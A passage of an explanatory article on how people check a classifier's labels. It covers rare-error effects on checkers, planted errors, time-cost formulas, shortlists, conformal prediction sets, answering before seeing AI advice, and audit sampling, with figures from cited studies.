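People sometimes respond to rarity in the opposite way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Other participants started to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject more of the ambiguous research proposals when clearly unethical ones became rare.

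Warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent this, nor did telling or paying them to be consistent. If checkers behave the same way, seeing fewer and fewer wrong labels might lead them to make more false rejections rather than miss more errors. For example, a moderator might start to reject the label "toxic" for comments that they would have accepted as toxic a month earlier.

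Lyu, Levari and colleagues produced both effects with the same dots. They tested 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more if they were not.

The researchers suggest that people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. With feedback, people notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". Without it, they notice only that they now rarely say "blue". They may conclude from this that they have become too strict, and loosen their definition.

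Feedback is not the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and their participants still missed tools more often when tools were rare. But those participants knew how rare the tools were, and a tool is either in the picture or not, whereas there is no sharp line between purple and blue. Caruso and colleagues describe more realistic studies, of road hazards and blood cells, in which the extra caution disappeared without feedback but people did not clearly become more willing to report targets. Lyu and colleagues cite a similar result for fingerprint examiners.

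Checkers are therefore likely to miss more errors when they know, from feedback or a published accuracy figure, that the classifier is rarely wrong, and when they have to look for a definite mistake. They are likely to reject more correct labels when the boundary between classes is vague and they don't know how often the classifier is wrong. Levari's warned participants show that knowing errors will become rarer doesn't always prevent these false rejections. These predictions come from experiments in which people weren't checking a classifier's labels.

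Feedback can therefore help a moderator keep a steady definition of "toxic", but it can also teach them that wrong labels are hardly worth looking for. People may also carry habits from one checking job to the next. In a version of Lyu's experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had first done the task with feedback did not widen their definition when they repeated it without feedback.

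### Planted errors and bursts of practice

Efforts to make people better at finding rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists manipulations that Wolfe and others tried in seven experiments published in 2007, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was interrupting long stretches of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts of common targets and feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as they would if they had only become more willing to report a target.

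Caruso and colleagues explain that people relied on the bursts to judge how common targets were because the bursts were their only source of feedback. A team could use a similar burst by starting each shift with a practice batch in which half the labels are wrong. There is some evidence that such bursts help newly trained airport screeners, but checkers might learn to be alert only during the practice batch.

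False feedback can also lower the criterion. In a 2012 experiment, researchers told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. People then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Lyu and colleagues doubt this would keep working once people realised the feedback was unreliable.

Planting errors makes them more common throughout the job. Airport X-ray systems, for example, can insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and tell screeners afterwards whether they spotted the weapons. A team checking a classifier could similarly add wrong labels to the queue.

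*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested planted targets, with feedback, on people searching for a letter T among Ls. The planted targets reduced misses, and people searched longer before answering "absent", 3.0 seconds on average instead of 2.8. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers planted it. So planting wrong "canoe" labels may do little to help a checker catch wrong "wolf" labels. Planted errors should resemble the classifier's own mistakes, including the rare ones.

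The formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a team adds another 100 wrong labels that are equally hard to spot, the prevalence of errors rises from 1% to 10%. At 1%, the ideal checker with a sensitivity of 2 catches one of the ten real errors and rejects fewer than one correct label. At 10%, it catches between four and five of the real errors but rejects about 18 correct labels. Adding the wrong labels is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error is at least five times as bad as a false rejection, even before counting the time spent checking them.

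Planting known cases also takes time that people could spend in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting them in breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* tested a related method outside the laboratory, on a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images that people saw had known answers and came with feedback. The rest were unlabelled, and only 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the images with known answers also showed cancerous cells, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When the researchers increased the share among images with known answers to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. This change increased the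 overall share of cancerous cells from 20% to 30%, so people had reason to expect more of them.

In the same experiment, the researchers also tried correcting for the bias afterwards. If rarity changes people's criterion but not their sensitivity, their doubts still contain useful information that a yes/no answer doesn't record. Some participants therefore estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous. The researchers used the images with known answers to adjust each person's estimates, averaged nine people's adjusted estimates for each image, and then adjusted the averages in the same way.

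The last step mattered most. Before it, about three-quarters of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous, and a 50% cut-off would have missed them all. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, combining nine yes/no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while the adjusted probabilities missed about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells. These participants were labelling from scratch, but a checker could similarly estimate how likely a classifier's label is to be wrong. The team could then set the cut-off for rejecting labels, instead of leaving that to a checker who has seen hundreds of correct labels in a row.

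## The cost of a correct label and the design of the human step

Checking saves time overall only if relabelling the rejected items doesn't use up the time it saved, which is the fifth premise. A team can estimate this from five numbers:

- *v*, the average time it takes to check a label
- *s*, the average time it takes to label an item from scratch
- *a*, the classifier's accuracy
- *d*, the detection rate
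- *f*, the false-rejection rate, or the share of correct labels that the checker rejects

Someone has to check every item, which takes *v*. The checker then rejects the wrong labels they catch, a share (1 − a)d of all items, and some correct ones by mistake, a share af. Somebody has to label all of these from scratch, so

time per item = v + s × [(1 − a)d + af]

If the new labels are all correct, the only errors left are the ones the checker missed:

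share of labels still wrong = (1 − a)(1 − d)

A perfect checker catches every error and never rejects a correct label, so the time per item is *v* + *s*(1 − *a*). This is less than *s*, the time to label from scratch, whenever *a* is greater than *v*/*s*. To save time, the classifier needs to be right more than 25% of the time if labelling takes four times as long as checking, and more than 67% of the time if it takes 1.5 times as long. Most measured ratios of labelling time to checking time for class labels fall between 1.5 and 4.

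### Ten thousand photographs

Suppose a classifier has labelled 10,000 photographs and 90% of the labels are right. Checking a label takes 1.5 seconds and labelling a photograph takes 5. The checker catches half of the errors and never rejects a correct label. Checking takes 15,000 seconds and relabelling the 500 rejected photographs takes another 2,500. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes and the others stay the same:

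| | Total time | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 17,500 s | 500 |
| Checker catches 90% of errors | 19,500 s | 100 |
| Classifier is right 95% of the time | 16,250 s | 250 |
| Checking takes 1 second | 12,500 s | 500 |
| Labelling takes 10 seconds | 20,000 s | 500 |
| Checker rejects 5% of correct labels | 19,750 s | 500 |
| Label everything from scratch, with 3% human error | 50,000 s | 300 |

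Checking time has the largest effect on how long the job takes, because it applies to every photograph. The detection rate matters most for the quality of the labels. Raising it from 50% to 90% removes 400 errors and adds only 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. It also decides whether checking beats labelling from scratch. With this classifier, a checker has to catch at least 70% of the errors to leave no more than 300. (If relabelling also has a 3% error rate, the figure is 72%.)

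A higher detection rate usually requires slower checking, but the team has time for it. If the checker spent 3 seconds on each label and caught 90% of the errors, the job would take 34,500 seconds. That is twice as long as in the starting case and leaves a third as many errors, and it is still much faster than labelling everything from scratch.

Time alone is a poor guide, because each missed error saves 5 seconds of relabelling. A checker who accepts every label finishes in 15,000 seconds but leaves all 1,000 errors. If the classifier were always wrong, a checker who caught half of the errors would take 4 seconds per photograph, compared with 5 for labelling from scratch, but half of the final labels would be wrong.

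In the starting case, checking saves 32,500 seconds compared with labelling everything, but it leaves 200 more errors, so it saves about 160 seconds per extra error. If avoiding one wrong label is worth more than 160 seconds of somebody's time, the team should label everything or find a better way to check.

Improving the classifier may help less than the table suggests, since checkers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. For an ideal checker with a sensitivity of 2, cutting the classifier's errors from 1,000 to 500 would reduce missed errors from about 540 to 340, rather than to the 270 expected if the share missed stayed the same.

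### A faster labelling tool can make checking pointless

Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, derived the same break-even rule for boxes around objects. They simulated annotators who never made mistakes, and assumed that a check took 1.8 seconds. Drawing a box took 25.5 seconds with an older tool and 7 seconds with a newer one. They compared drawing every box with checking one proposed box first and drawing only if it was wrong. When the boxes had to fit closely, the average times were:

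| Program proposing the boxes | Drawing tool | Draw every box | Check one box first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Slow | 25.5 s | 23.0 s |
| Weak | Fast | 7.0 s | 7.6 s |
| Strong | Fast | 7.0 s | 3.5 s |

These times imply that the weak program's first box was good enough about 17% of the time. Checking saves time if more than 7% of boxes are good enough with the slow tool (1.8/25.5), or more than 26% with the fast tool (1.8/7). The same suggestions therefore saved time with the slow tool but wasted it with the fast one.

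The same reasoning applies to class labels. Gygli and Ferrari's annotators took 11.5 seconds per label with a menu and 4.5 seconds by speaking. If a check took 1.5 seconds, a classifier would need to be right more than 13% of the time for checking its labels to be faster overall than using the menu, and more than 33% of the time for it to be faster than speaking.

Konyushkova and colleagues also proved that an annotator should check another proposal only if its chance of being right exceeds the ratio of checking time to drawing time. With the weak program and the fast tool, checking every proposal before drawing took 31.8 seconds per box. After an annotator rejects one or two proposals, asking them for the label is often quicker than showing another proposal.

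### Sending rejected items to someone else

A checker who must supply the right label after each rejection has a reason to accept doubtful labels, as the experiment with emissions figures showed. A team can remove that reason by letting the checker answer only yes or no and sending rejected items to another person. If this person doesn't see the rejected label, it can't influence them.

In *It is better to Verify*, Weber, Piovano and Bradford (2021) tested this arrangement on German requests to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Each request needed an intent, such as playing music, and labels for its important words. One trained annotator labelled each request from scratch, while another judged the labels proposed by the existing language model. Checkers accepted 97% of the proposals, and labelling took 2.5 times as long as checking. Checking everything and relabelling the rejected 3% would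 therefore take 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43 times as long as labelling everything from scratch.

The checkers rejected 3% of the proposals, and at that rate the 0.43 is the same whatever share of the errors they caught. If they rejected no correct proposals and caught 90% of the errors, about 0.3% of all the requests still had wrong labels. If they caught only half, 3% did.

Weber and colleagues therefore also asked specialists to look for errors in a sample. The specialists found 66% fewer human errors in the checked labels than in labels made from scratch. But the sample included only requests for which the checker had accepted the proposed label, and the specialists could see the labels they were judging, so they could have missed the same plausible mistakes as the checker.

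The language models that the team trained on the two sets of labels provide better evidence. Models trained on the checked labels made 4% to 14% fewer mistakes about intent, depending on the type of model, when tested on requests whose labels three annotators had agreed on. The checked labels were also slightly more consistent, perhaps because a proposed label steers people towards the same choice when a request has several valid interpretations.

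A second person has to examine the item again. This extra work hardly matters when checkers reject 3% of labels, but it matters a lot when they reject 40%. Checkers may also reject more correct labels if rejecting a label takes them no further work. The second person's label helps to reveal these mistakes, because if it matches the classifier's, the checker was probably wrong to reject the classifier's label.

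### A shortlist instead of one suggestion

A shortlist gives people somewhere to go when the first suggestion is wrong. In Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, 54 crowd workers assigned one of 21 labels to questions from phone company customers. Some saw all the labels in alphabetical order. Others saw a model's five likeliest labels, with bars showing its confidence, and could click to see the rest. The researchers used a weak model and a stronger one:

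| | No help | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice was right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Right label was in the top five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Workers were right | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Average time per question | 9.4 s | 8.8 s | 9.1 s |
| Workers followed a wrong first choice | – | 11% | 26% |

The shortlist cut labelling time by only 3% to 6%. With the weak model, workers took 6.5 seconds per question when they stayed within the shortlist but 14.7 seconds when they opened the full list, which they did for 29% of the questions. At these speeds, the saving would disappear if they opened it for more than about 35%. The full list was slow partly because it was also sorted by the model's confidence, so workers couldn't learn where each label was. Desmond and colleagues suggest keeping an alphabetical list next to the shortlist.

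The stronger model did not make workers more accurate. Its first choice was wrong less often, but workers followed a larger share of those wrong choices. They ended up giving the model's wrong answer on about 11% of all questions with the strong model and 6% with the weak one. The researchers think the weak model may have made people more cautious because it was often confidently wrong. With about 18 people in each group, the difference may not hold elsewhere.

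A different problem with longer lists is that people can fail to pick the right label even when it is there. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 people label photographs using 1,000 ImageNet classes. People saw no suggestions, one suggestion, ten, or a list whose length depended on the classifier's confidence. Those with suggestions labelled about ten of their 16 photographs correctly, compared with seven for those without. But when people labelled ordinary photographs wrongly, the right label had been on the list 80% of the time with ten suggestions and 60% of the time with the variable-length list.

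The best format depended on the photograph. For distorted photographs that were still easy to classify, people were right 90% of the time with one suggestion, 86% with ten and 80% with the variable list. For hard, undistorted photographs with fairly short variable lists, they were right 56% of the time with one suggestion, 65% with ten and 74% with the variable list. When the variable lists for hard photographs were longer, accuracy with them fell to 53%.

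The variable lists came from conformal prediction, a method that uses items with known labels to set a cut-off for including a class. The team chooses how often the list should contain the right label, for example 95% of the time. The list may have only one entry when the classifier's confidence is high, and it gets longer as confidence falls. The method guarantees the chosen rate only as an average over all items, so the rate may not hold for the hardest ones or for new kinds of photograph.

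Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared lists of varying length with fixed lists of three that contained the right label about equally often. They asked each of 450 people to identify either objects, emotions in online comments, or types of name. People were more accurate with the variable lists on all three tasks, but not consistently faster. Accuracy improved most when the list had a single entry, from which people could also tell that the model was sure.

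For the comments, though, people averaged 59% with the variable lists, while the model's first choice was right 67% of the time. A better list doesn't guarantee that the person adds anything. (The emotion in a short comment is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers.)

### Asking for the person's own answer first

People who have already committed to an answer should be less swayed by one they are shown afterwards. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's assessment straight away. The other eight recorded their own first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers.

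When the AI reported a finding, the radiologists who saw its assessment immediately agreed 71% of the time, and those who answered first agreed 65% of the time. Answering first made people less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. For the findings on which the researchers expected least disagreement between experts, the results were:

| | AI shown immediately | Own answer first |
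|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologists' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If we take these figures at face value, answering first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. The AI in this study was right 94% of the time across all findings, and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups (91% and 90%). The differences in the table are small compared with their uncertainty, so the two-thirds threshold is only a rough guide.

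Those who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. They found it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group. Answering first therefore protected them from bad advice mostly by making them ignore advice in general.

Other tests of answering first have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment in which it made people rely less on wrong advice, one in which it improved accuracy slightly, and one in which it had no effect. The kind of explanation people see afterwards may also matter. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people answered first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who had seen the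 AI's choice with an ordinary explanation. The explanation aimed at their own answer was apparently persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

Both groups of radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray, so answering first added no measurable time, because they had to study the image anyway. It would add far more time in ordinary labelling, where answering first means labelling every item from scratch. For the 10,000 photographs, this would take 50,000 seconds before anyone had looked at the classifier's labels.

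A team can get much better labels than either a person or a classifier would produce alone if the person labels every photograph from scratch and someone else settles the disagreements with the classifier. Suppose there are 10,000 photographs, the person takes 5 seconds on each and is wrong on 3%, the classifier is wrong on 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 1,250 photographs. If the second person settled each of these correctly in 5 seconds, the whole job would take about 56,000 seconds and leave at most 30 errors. In practice more would remain, because a blurry photograph can mislead both the person and the classifier.

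Recording people's first answers also makes it possible to measure how much they rely on the AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes experiments that do this by having people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. A team could do the same with a few hundred items to find out how often its checkers change a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one.

### Checking only the doubtful labels

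A team can use the classifier's confidence scores to decide which labels people should see. Suppose the classifier is right about 98% of the photographs in the half it is more confident about, and 82% of the rest. Overall, it is still right 90% of the time. If checkers still catch half of the errors, the options are:

| | Total time | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 17,500 s | 500 |
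| Check the doubtful half, accept the rest | 9,750 s | 550 |
| Label the doubtful half from scratch, accept the rest | 25,000 s | 250 |
| Label everything from scratch | 50,000 s | 300 |

Checking the confident half takes 7,750 seconds, including relabelling, and catches 50 errors, which is 155 seconds per error. Checking the doubtful half takes about 22 seconds per error. The team could therefore stop checking the confident labels and use the time to label doubtful photographs from scratch.

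The third row uses a 3% human error rate for the doubtful photographs, which may be too low. Cresswell and colleagues found that items with uncertain model predictions were also harder for people. If people were wrong on 5% of the doubtful half, that plan would leave 350 errors.

The plan depends on knowing how accurate the confident labels are, and a classifier's own scores can be misleading. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) developed a way to set the cut-off safely. Experts first label a random sample. For each possible cut-off, the team uses these labels to calculate an upper limit on the errors that would remain if it accepted every label with a confidence score above that cut-off. It then accepts as many labels as it can while keeping that limit below its target, and sends the rest to experts. The proof doesn't require the confidence scores to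 be accurate, but experts have to label more items when the scores are poor.

The researchers set a target of at most 5% wrong labels, with a 95% chance of meeting it, and compared this method with two fixed cut-offs. GPT-4o labelled the texts and an older image classifier labelled the photographs. Each cell shows the share of expert labels saved, followed by the share of labels left wrong:

| | Accept if stated uncertainty is below 10% | Accept if below 5% | Cut-off set from a sample |
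|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 63%, 10.1% | 25%, 0.8% | 28%, 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 50%, 7.1% | 3%, 0.1% | 18%, 3.8% |
| Political bias of articles | 18%, 3.0% | 8%, 1.1% | 14%, 4.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 60%, 3.2% | 53%, 2.0% | 60%, 4.7% |

(The errors in the last column are the level that 95% of 1,000 repeated runs stayed below.)

The 10% cut-off worked well in two of the four datasets but left too many errors in the other two, and a team would have needed some expert labels to know which were which. Using a second model can also help. Training a program to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article on political bias raised the share of expert labels saved from 14% with GPT-4o alone to 42%.

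The riskiest mistakes are those the classifier is confident about, because nobody checks them. They can also multiply if the classifier keeps learning from its own labels. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, by Liao, Kar and Fidler, describes a system that asked people only about images whose labels still seemed doubtful, and retrained its classifier as answers came in. When the classifier was confident in a wrong label, each round could make it more confident. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping a small set of images with known labels and rejecting any update that did worse on them.

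In simulations with 125,000 images and 100 classes, Liao and colleagues' system reached 80% accuracy with 0.35 human answers per image, and 87% with about one. This is high accuracy for so few answers, but 13% to 20% of the labels were still wrong. Images that needed no human answer usually showed one clear object in the centre. The team recommends limiting the number of answers per image and sending the hardest remaining images to experts, because asking more ordinary workers rarely settles the label.

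### Relabelling a sample without seeing the labels

None of these designs measures how many errors a team's checkers miss. The simplest way to find out is to take a random sample of items with accepted labels and have a skilled person label them from scratch without seeing those labels.

In the starting case, checkers accepted 9,500 labels, of which 500 were wrong. A random sample of 400 accepted labels would contain about 21 wrong ones. Allowing for chance, the team could estimate that between 3.1% and 7.5% of all accepted labels were wrong, or roughly 290 to 710. Since the checkers caught 500 errors, the team could estimate that they detected between 41% and 63% of all errors. Labelling the sample takes 2,000 seconds, which adds 11% to the time spent on the job. Halving the width of the estimated range would require four times as many photographs.

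The person relabelling the sample also makes mistakes. At a 3% error rate, they would get about 11 of the correctly labelled photographs wrong, so the team would see about 32 disagreements instead of 21. Someone should settle each disagreement, preferably without knowing which label came from the classifier. This takes little time, but it misses photographs that the person and the classifier both gave the same wrong label.

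A team doesn't have to sample all labels at the same rate. If it is worried about wolves labelled as dogs, it can sample those classes more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Candès and colleagues' method makes this correction by weighting each error, so an error on an item that had a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times.

Planting errors also measures the detection rate, but only for the kinds of mistake the team thought to plant. A random sample contains the classifier's own mistakes, including ones nobody expected. Because the sampling happens after the checkers have finished, it doesn't change their behaviour.

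### What the labels are for

A team building a training dataset can usually tolerate some missed errors, especially if they are few and scattered. It can save a lot of work by checking only the labels the classifier was unsure of and accepting the rest, as long as it also checks a sample of the result. Errors that follow a pattern are more worrying, because a classifier trained on the dataset will learn them.

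Checked labels are much less suitable for measuring a classifier's accuracy, because they tend to favour the classifier that suggested them, as with GPT-4 and the New York quotes. In the starting case, the classifier is right 90% of the time but would score 95%, since each missed error counts as a correct answer. A second classifier that is also right 90% of the time, but makes unrelated mistakes, would score only about 86%, because it would be marked wrong whenever it was right and the checked label was wrong. The classifier that suggested the labels would therefore appear to make about a third as many mistakes as an equally accurate one.

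Labelling a random sample without suggestions avoids this. Labelling a thousand photographs would take 5,000 seconds, less than a third of the time it takes to check all 10,000. It would give an estimate of the classifier's accuracy to within about two percentage points, not counting the labellers' own errors.

When the aim is to catch mistakes before somebody acts on them, the detection rate for the most harmful mistakes matters most. Adding a person doesn't always raise it. In Fogliato's study, the AI alone missed 9% of the findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists who saw its assessment immediately missed 14%, and those who gave their own answer first missed 15%. Both groups must have dismissed some of the AI's correct warnings. A clinic using this system might do better to let a radiologist add urgent findings freely, but require a second opinion before anyone dismisses one that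 the AI has reported.

The second person should also judge the match without knowing what the first one decided. The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric matches separately, but seeing the same proposed match could still bias both people towards accepting it. An operator could reduce this risk by showing the second person several similar faces, without saying which one the system chose or whether the right one is there. That would take longer than a yes/no check, but a mistaken match could lead to somebody's arrest.
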